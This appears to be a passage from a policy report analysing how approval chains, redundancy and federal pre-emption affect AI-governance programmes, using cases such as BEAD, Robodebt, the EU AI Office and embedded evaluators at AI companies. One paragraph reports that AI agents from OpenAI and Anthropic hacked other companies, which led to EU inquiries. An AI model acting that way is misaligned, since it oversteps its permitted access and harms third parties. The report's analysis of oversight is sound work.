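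An American programme shows how having many levels can lengthen a timetable. In November 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like EDA is part of the Department of Commerce, had to work with 56 states and territories. The statute and NTIA's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2022) set out roughly the following stages.

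| Stage | Who had to act |
|---|---|
| Letter of intent and planning grant | The state, then NTIA |
| Five-year plan | The state, after consulting local groups |
| National map of places without service | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), with challenges from states and companies |
| Division of the money | NTIA |
| Initial proposal | The state, then NTIA |
| Corrections to the list of eligible places | Local governments, nonprofits and companies, then the state, then NTIA |
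| Choice of companies | Bidders and the state |
| Final proposal | The state and the public, then NTIA |
| Construction | Companies, permit offices and owners of utility poles |

NTIA announced each state's share in June 2023, 19 months after the law passed. By January 2025 it had approved three final proposals, from Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada. After the change of government, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* of June 2025 dropped the preference for fibre-optic cable and several conditions on labour and climate. It also ordered every state to hold at least one more round of bidding, including the three whose proposals had been approved. NTIA approved the first 18 proposals under the new rules in November 2025, four years after Congress provided the money.

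No state had refused to take part, and the money was available from the start, much as in Oakland. The sequence took so long that a new administration could change the terms before most states had finished it.

A faster programme had just gone badly, which was a reason not to cut most of NTIA's stages. In December 2020 the FCC announced the results of an auction that bypassed the states and awarded $9.2 billion over ten years directly to companies. It later asked winners to give up money for places such as car parks and airports. In August 2022 it rejected two of the largest winners, LTD Broadband and Starlink, because it doubted that they could deliver what they had promised. The map corrections and the states' checks on bidders were meant to prevent such mistakes. A better design might have kept those checks and dropped the five-year plans and the separate initial proposals, from which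 NTIA learned much less about whether a company could build a network.

### One enforcer for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act allows a comparison between central and national enforcement within one law. As Marcelin notes, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Developers of these models must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

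No national parliament had to create an authority for the rules on general-purpose models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules, which national authorities enforce, have yet to begin.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after that power took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about how they handle large-scale risks.

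Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph thinks centralized enforcement avoids the fragmentation that slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which depends on 27 national authorities with uneven resources.

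Other differences between the two sets of rules could also explain the quicker start. The AI Office deals with fairly few developers, whereas the high-risk rules cover a much larger and more varied group of companies. Most of these developers had also signed a voluntary code of practice, so they had a guide to compliance without waiting for a technical standard.

The Act's transparency rules allow a closer comparison, because the same duty has different enforcers. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces this duty if one company provides both the chatbot and the underlying model. National authorities enforce it for most other chatbots. B.T. reported that Denmark had not appointed its supervisor when the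 rules took effect. On the first day, the AI Office could therefore enforce the duty for a Danish user of a large AI developer's own chatbot, but a user of a local shop's chatbot, built on another company's model, had no national enforcer. The rule and its start date were the same in both cases, so Denmark's missing appointment accounts for the difference.

Relying on one central authority risks leaving the whole EU uncovered if that authority is late. If each authority independently has a 0.7 chance of being ready on time, about 19 of 27 national authorities would be ready on average, and it would be extremely unlikely that all or none were. With one central authority, there would be a 0.3 chance that none of the EU is covered.

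The AI Office's small staff adds to this risk. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, but it also advises the national authorities. The 2026 amendment also made the office responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

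It is also too early to know whether the office will change what companies do. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The office's first serious test came when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, and it began inquiries into both developers. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these incidents. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December. A central enforcer reached this point within four months, but the courts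 may still have to decide how far its powers go.

### Shortening the oversight chain

These methods can be applied to the law on human oversight, whose ten steps had a combined chance of 0.107 at an illustrative 0.8 each. Suppose an existing regulator already has a statute broad enough to cover critical decisions by AI, and adopts a technical standard that has already been published. It then needs no sponsor, no vote in the legislature, no new mandate and no new standard. Six steps remain. The regulator still has to define critical decisions, find competent inspectors, get companies to comply, catch those that do not and win in court. The overseers still have to change outcomes. The chance is now

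0.8⁶ = 0.26

That is almost two and a half times the original figure, but it assumes that the remaining steps are as likely to succeed as before. A company may have a stronger case in court against an old statute than against one written for the purpose. A borrowed standard may also measure the wrong thing. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its use of AI. An organisation could meet it and still give overseers too little time to correct a decision.

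| Version of the chain | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten steps, all at 0.8 | 0.107 |
| Six steps, all at 0.8 | 0.262 |
| Six steps, with court review at 0.5 | 0.164 |
| Six steps, with court review and overseers' influence both at 0.5 | 0.102 |

If the borrowed standard lowers only the chance of winning in court, the shorter chain remains better until that chance falls below about one in three. If the standard also makes overseers less effective, the advantage can disappear. Removing the four steps also leaves in place the step most likely to fail. If overseers have only a 0.1 chance of real influence, the six-step chain has a 0.03 chance of success.

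### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies arranged outside scrutiny that required almost no chain of policy action. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

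Each arrangement needed only the consent of the company and the evaluator. No legislature had to define an evaluator or vote on a budget, and no court had to approve the access. The evaluators could begin at once, whereas Amodei's proposal to require such access still needs an act of Congress.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but a bank cannot end its supervision because it dislikes a report. An AI company that volunteered for scrutiny can decline to renew it. If a company had, hypothetically, a 0.9 chance of renewing access each year, the chance that it would do so five years in a row would be 0.59. Refusal is more likely in years when the evaluators have found something serious.

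Evaluators who know this may soften a report to keep their access, even if nobody asks them to. They also cannot order a company to do anything. If they find a dangerous model, either the company has to accept the finding and act on it, or public pressure has to make it act. This is why their rights to publish, and the exceptions to those rights, matter a great deal.

The arrangements are still useful. A legislature that later wants to require such access will know which documents evaluators needed and how often companies redacted material, and opponents will find it harder to argue that the idea is unworkable. The arrangements help less with structural risk, because someone inside an AI company can observe how it trains and tests a model, but a slow loss of human influence would happen mostly among its customers.

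### What approvals are for

Some approvals exist to stop bad policies, but the calculations so far treat every approval as an obstacle. Suppose that of 100 proposed policies, 70 are useful and 30 are harmful. A reviewer blocks 80 percent of the harmful policies and, by mistake, 10 percent of the useful ones. A second, independent reviewer with the same error rates then reviews the remaining policies.

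| Number of reviews | Useful policies adopted | Harmful policies adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 |
| One | 63 | 6 |
| Two | 57 | 1 |

The first review stops 24 harmful policies and blocks seven useful ones, which is a very good trade. The second stops about five more harmful policies and blocks about six more useful ones. The second review may still be worthwhile if the harmful policies would ruin lives and the useful ones are minor conveniences. In practice, a second reviewer often reads the same documents as the first and misses the same faults, so the real benefit is probably smaller. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that it is seldom best to keep or remove every approval on a long list.

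Australian officials shortened the chain of approvals for the scheme that became known as Robodebt by relying on a legal power they did not have. From 2015, the welfare agency used automated comparisons with tax records to claim money back from people on benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this method would need new legislation. According to the proposal that went to ministers, it needed none. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

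Someone who wants fewer approvals can reply that Robodebt needed only one, a legal check by a person with the authority to stop the scheme. Designers can keep approvals in which someone independent looks for a specific error or protects a specific right, and cut those in which an office only confirms that another office has already agreed. Courts belong in the first group, even though companies also use them to delay rules, because a person who wrongly loses a benefit to an AI system's decision may have nowhere else to go.

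Linder and Peters objected that ease of implementation is a poor test of a good policy. They argued that governments should start from "what we want to do, not what we can do easily". Their example was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Its designers chose social insurance partly because the government already knew how to run such programmes. Implementation went well, despite the large number of private doctors and hospitals involved. But Linder and Peters thought the programme badly suited to the people it served, because patients had to pay part of the cost themselves and few older people can raise their incomes when their medical bills rise.

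They anticipated the obvious objection that a goal nobody can implement is worth very little. They replied that a government pursuing an ambitious goal may make gradual progress towards it or find a more inventive way to reach it. They also argued that an easy policy can get in the way of a better one, because it uses up resources and leaves behind services and facilities that a later programme has to work around.

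Medicare's history can be used to argue for or against accepting a less generous programme in order to start sooner. Medicare began paying for care in July 1966, less than a year after it became law, and covered about 19 million people. A more generous design might have taken years longer or failed in Congress. However, the programme did not limit patients' own payments, and Congress found this hard to fix later. It passed a limit in 1988 but repealed it the following year, after many older people objected to paying for it.

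A shorter chain of approvals is a reason to prefer one design over another only if both would achieve the goal. For human oversight, the law that needs the fewest approvals is one that requires only the overseer's signature. Such a law might be worse than none, because legislators would regard the matter as settled. An expiry date would force them to reconsider it, but would also add a vote to the chain every few years.

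## Designs that split a programme or open several routes

A government that cannot remove any more steps from a programme can still change how they fit together. It can work on several steps at once, divide the programme into parts that are each worth having on their own, or pursue one goal by several routes. These designs affect the chance of success very differently, although people describe all of them as working "in parallel".

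### Two meanings of "parallel"

*Simultaneous required steps* happen at the same time and must all succeed. The preparations for Europe's high-risk AI rules had this form. Working on all the steps at once is faster and gives early agreements less time to lapse, but the steps' chances of success still multiply together.

*Alternative routes* are separate chains to the same end, of which one success is enough. If each of *m* independent routes succeeds with probability *P*, the formula for repeated requests gives the chance that at least one succeeds:

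1 − (1 − P)^m

Suppose a ministry pays two teams, each with an even chance of success. If both are writing a test for human oversight and the ministry needs only one test, its chance of getting one is 0.75. If one team is writing the test and the other is training inspectors to use it, the ministry needs both to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.25, even though the organisation chart would look much the same.

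The next table applies the formula to three illustrative routes. The top row uses the ten-step law on human oversight, which had a 0.107 chance of completing every step when each step had a 0.8 chance of success.

| Chance of each route | Two routes | Three routes | Five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Extra routes help much less when each one is long. A government would need seven independent ten-step routes for a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. Cutting a single route from ten steps to six raises its chance of success to 0.26, a larger gain than a second ten-step route would bring, and probably costs less.

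### Dividing Oakland into seven parts

A *separable component* is a part of a programme that is useful even if the other parts fail. In a 1982 critique, Bowen imagined the Oakland programme as seven such components, each needing ten of the 70 clearances. If each clearance has a 0.9 chance of being granted, each component has a 0.35 chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.95. If each clearance has a 0.8 chance, the chance that at least one component succeeds is 0.55, though Bowen's table swaps the success and failure figures in that row.

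| Chance of each clearance | At least one component | At least four | All seven | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.00000016 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.0006 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.71 | 0.028 | 4.2 |

Splitting a programme does not change the chance of completing all of it. The higher figures come from using a lower standard of success, and whether that standard is acceptable depends on how much one component is worth by itself.

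Some components of the Oakland programme depended on each other. A marine terminal is useful without an aircraft hangar, but the long-term unemployed needed both the hangar, which would create jobs, and a training course, which would give them the skills for those jobs. An official who counted the finished hangar as one success out of two would have overstated what the programme had done for them, because without the training the jobs would go to people who already had the skills.

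The expected value of a split programme depends heavily on what one component is worth if the other fails. In an invented example, a programme has two components, each with an independent 0.35 chance of success, and is worth 100 points if both succeed. If each component is worth 50 points alone, the programme is worth 35 points on average. If neither is worth anything alone, the average falls to about 12. If one component without the other does 20 points of harm, perhaps because it persuades legislators that they have solved the problem, the average falls to about 3.

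Proposals against structural AI risk differ a great deal in how easily they can be split into parts that are useful on their own. A yearly figure for AI's share of output would be useful to economists and voters even if no government ever set a threshold for action. The law on human oversight is much harder to divide, because inspectors can do little without a definition of critical decisions, and a technical standard does nothing if companies can ignore it. The EU's AI Act is in between. Its duties for general-purpose models could begin in 2025, before the rules on high-risk systems.

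Legislators can also split a bill to get part of it through, since a smaller bill gives opponents less to object to. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act began this way, as a stand-alone bill that its sponsors drew from the broader Great American AI Act.

The drawback of splitting is that it undoes the trades that get a package passed. If a bill contains a popular duty to notify people and an unpopular duty to prevent discrimination, supporters of notices have a reason to vote for both. Once the two are separate, the notice duty may pass and leave the discrimination duty without enough votes. Colorado ended up with roughly this result, although its legislators got there by rewriting one law.

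### Twenty attempts

People promoting a policy also have limited time. Bowen compared three ways to use 20 attempts, each with an independent 0.8 chance of success.

| Use of the 20 attempts | Chance of at least one complete policy |
|---|---|
| One policy of 20 steps, one attempt at each | 0.012 |
| Two policies of 10 steps, one attempt at each step | 0.203 |
| One policy of 10 steps, up to two attempts at each | 0.665 |

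Two short policies are far better than one long one, and one short policy with second attempts is better still. When there are two policies, a single refusal ends one of them and wastes the approvals it had already received. If a refused step can be tried again, a refusal adds one more request, and the policy fails only if the same step is refused twice. Engineers likewise duplicate the parts of a machine most likely to break instead of building a second machine.

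Bowen's rule of two attempts per step is stricter than necessary. A campaigner who can spend the 20 attempts wherever they are needed will complete the ten-step policy if at least ten attempts succeed, and the chance of that is over 0.999. Completing all ten steps takes 12.5 attempts on average.

These figures again assume that a second request is as likely to succeed as the first. If second requests succeed only 20 percent of the time, the ten-step policy's chance of success in Bowen's third case falls from 0.665 to 0.17, below the 0.203 for two policies. The two plans have equal chances when about 26 percent of second requests succeed.

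A small organisation should therefore usually choose one policy with few steps and stay with it, keeping some time in reserve for steps that go wrong. A group that endorses a dozen bills and attends one hearing for each is relying on every committee to agree the first time. Moving to another policy makes sense after a refusal that looks permanent, or when the new policy doesn't need approval from the person who refused.

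### How many countries must act

National policies can be alternative routes or steps that are all required at the same time, depending on how many countries have to take part. Suppose five countries consider the tax on AI revenues, and each has the same illustrative probability of adopting it, independently of the others.

| Chance that each country acts | All five must act | Three are enough | One is enough |
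|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.9997 |

If each of five governments independently has an even chance of acting, the chance of success is 0.03 when all five must act and 0.97 when one is enough. One country is enough for some useful work, such as developing a good measure of AI's share of corporate decisions, because other governments can copy the measure. Three might be enough if they have most of the customers that AI companies want to reach.

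Competition between countries makes a tax depend more on all five of them acting. If companies can move taxable revenue abroad cheaply, one untaxed country with good data centres limits the rate that the other four can charge. Each of the four then loses revenue and has a reason to cut its own rate. Limits on automation face the same problem if companies can sell to customers in a strict country from a lax one.

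The incentive to stay out may also be strongest for the last country, because it can attract companies from all the others. The countries' decisions are then not independent. If the first four each have a 0.5 chance of joining and the fifth has only a 0.2 chance once the others have joined, the chance of getting all five falls from 0.03 to 0.01. Pressure from allies could instead make the last country more likely to join.

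Governments can try to rely on the cooperation of fewer countries by taxing sales to domestic customers or by collecting tax that another country leaves uncollected. The global minimum tax that more than 130 governments agreed to in 2021 includes a rule of the second kind. If a large company's profits are taxed at less than 15 percent in one country, other countries where it operates can collect some of the difference, so a low-tax country gains less by staying out. But in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from that rule. A tax on AI revenues would depend even more on American cooperation, because many of the largest AI companies are American.

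A similar question arises inside a single country. If people keep control of the state, they may be able to use it to regain influence over the economy and culture. Protecting human influence in any one of the three would then be a route to protecting it in all of them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that losing influence in one system speeds its loss in the others, so that a remedy has to hold in every one. With an independent, even chance of success in each system, the overall chance is 0.875 if one success is enough and 0.125 if all three are needed. That difference is larger than any plausible improvement in the individual remedies would make, and nobody has evidence that would settle which view is right.

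### When one event closes several routes

A *common cause* is a single event that can make several steps or routes fail together. A Boeing 747 has four engines partly so that it can keep flying if one or two fail, but in 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four. The crew restarted them after leaving the cloud and landed safely.

Two independent routes with a 0.5 chance each give a 0.75 chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose that an event with a 0.2 chance of occurring would defeat both. If each route still has a 0.5 chance overall, it must succeed 62.5 percent of the time when the event does not happen, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

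0.8 × (1 − 0.375²) = 0.69

The loss looks small with two routes but grows as designers add more.

| Number of routes | All independent | Shared event with a 0.2 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

Adding more routes cannot raise the chance of success above 0.8. With two routes, halving the chance of the shared event would raise the chance of success to 0.77, slightly more than adding a third route would. Before adding a route, a designer should therefore ask what could defeat the existing routes and whether it would also defeat the new one.

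### State laws and federal pre-emption

American states seem to offer many alternative routes, because each can pass an AI law without waiting for Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its requirements are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

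Laws of this type can work as alternatives because developers sell the same models everywhere. If a company publishes its safety framework to satisfy California, people in Ohio can read it too. Laws on the use of AI are different, since a notice law in Colorado does not help a job applicant in Ohio. These laws are separable components of a national policy, each useful where it applies but unable to replace the others.

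Similar bills also tend to meet similar opponents. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, reports that after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills as too onerous for the industry, state legislators returned with narrower ones on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophe prevention. Fifty states therefore give supporters many chances to adjust a proposal, but far fewer than fifty of those chances are independent.

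A bigger shared risk is *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, so one act of Congress could end many state laws at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block state enforcement, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

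President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

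If EPIC is right, the executive branch is a weaker common cause than it appears. A task force has to challenge state laws case by case, and a state that wins keeps its law. But the cases may depend on the same argument, and a Supreme Court ruling on that argument would bind every state. The threat to broadband money can also discourage many legislatures at once, even if no judge rules on a state law.

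Congress could remove more of the doubt. A June 2026 draft House bill would have prohibited states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of what California and New York require of developers falls within those areas, so one vote could close both routes. The act would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI, which makes state laws on human oversight or hiring software less vulnerable.

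How much protection is lost to pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. As an invented example, suppose California's and New York's laws each have an independent 0.8 chance of surviving everything except pre-emption. The chance that at least one survives is 0.96. If Congress has a 0.2 chance of overriding both, this falls to 0.77. But if the federal law imposes the same duties, the chance that some version of the protection is in force is 0.97. The federal law is then an alternative route, though a later Congress could repeal it and leave no state law in place.

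Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, now wants what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would keep the states available as backups. Judges would also have a new question to decide, because a company could argue that a state law is merely different from the federal one and not more protective.

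As of late November 2026, no federal attempt to override state AI laws had become law. The new Democratic majorities make a broad ban on state laws unlikely. Strong federal rules could still be vetoed, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but allows that a federal standard may follow. For the next two years, the courts may therefore be more likely than Congress to make a decision that affects many states at once.

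### The case for duplication in government

Critics of state AI laws often object to the duplication itself. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government with the example of an airliner that had a rudder problem in flight, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that many such backups make airliners reliable, while government reformers were trying to remove every overlap between agencies.

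If each alternative route fails one time in ten, every independent backup adds the same cost but divides the chance of total failure by ten. A government can therefore build a reliable service from several unreliable offices, which may be easier than making one office almost perfect.

Landau also thought that overlap helps people find mistakes. *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), from the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his view that nobody could detect an error with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), from the same blog, gives an example. The Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch and had little reason to think this excessive until SpaceX developed a rocket that could do it for under $100 million.

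Jonathan Bendor developed the theory in *Parallel Systems*, a 1985 book on redundancy in government. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, Bendor imagines a car with two brake circuits, each of which can stop it. The example depends on the circuits working independently, and even then the second circuit does not help if the driver never presses the pedal.

Donald Chisholm, whom Landau had advised, studied public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Oakland. Critics wanted to merge the roughly thirty-five organisations that ran or oversaw the area's buses, trains and ferries. *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (Chisholm 1992) argues that formally separate agencies can coordinate through informal contacts, and that mergers have often been expensive and achieved little. Chisholm notes that reformers usually recommend a monopoly for government, even though private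 companies face pressure to compete.

### Cost, conflict and neglect

Backups cost money, and much of the duplication in government was never meant as a backup. In 2011 federal auditors counted 80 programmes for economic development, EDA's field, and 47 for employment and job training. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* attributes the overlap to the way Congress divides its work among committees, each of which protects its own subject by creating and keeping its own programmes. The overlap may still be useful, but nobody chose it for reliability or checked that the programmes would fail independently.

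Doran's example of useful overlap is food stamps and the earned income tax credit, both of which help poor Americans. They may back each other up better than two independent programmes would, because a worker who loses a job stops earning the tax credit but may become eligible for food stamps. Designers adding a second route should prefer one that works when the first fails. Food stamps and the tax credit both still depend on Congress, though, which could cut them in the same budget.

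Duplicate bodies can also create duplicate work for those who deal with them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors on public-private projects in China faced higher compliance costs where the bureaucracy was more redundant (*Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue similarly for uniform national standards in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

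But rules that differ do not always conflict. California usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. The rules would conflict only if one state forbade what another required. Meeting many slightly different rules is still a burden, but that is a stronger argument for common forms and definitions than for leaving only one body able to act.

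A more serious problem is that each body may leave the work to the other. Suppose one inspectorate would catch a dangerous practice 80 percent of the time. The government adds a second, and each relaxes because it expects the other to look. If each now has an independent 50 percent chance of catching the practice, together they have a 75 percent chance, which is worse than the original inspectorate alone. Adding the second inspectorate helps only if each keeps its own chance above about 55 percent.

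*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses a mathematical model to study agencies that are given the same task, choose how hard to work, and may disagree with the politicians who created them. Several agencies can achieve less than one because each relies on the others. Duplication helps most when the agencies do not share the politicians' aims, and less when even one of them nearly does. Colorado's 2024 AI law gave enforcement only to the attorney general, who had publicly asked for the law to be changed. A second enforcer might have kept more pressure on companies, but it would also have given them another reason to fight the bill.

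The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards at nuclear plants could reduce security if they share a weakness, rely on one another, or encourage managers to take more risks. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replies that this is a reason to think carefully about numbers but does not show that more guards would bring no benefit. The same is true of adding agencies. A legislature can reduce neglect by giving each agency its own duties and making it publish what it checked, so that inactivity is easy to see.

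The outside evaluators at AI companies would benefit from this kind of check. OpenAI has four, each working within an agreed scope. If the scopes do not overlap, the four evaluations are simultaneous required steps, and no other evaluator is placed to catch a danger that one misses. If they do overlap, the evaluators are backups only to the extent that they use different methods. METR evaluates both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a danger that its tests miss could go unnoticed at both companies.
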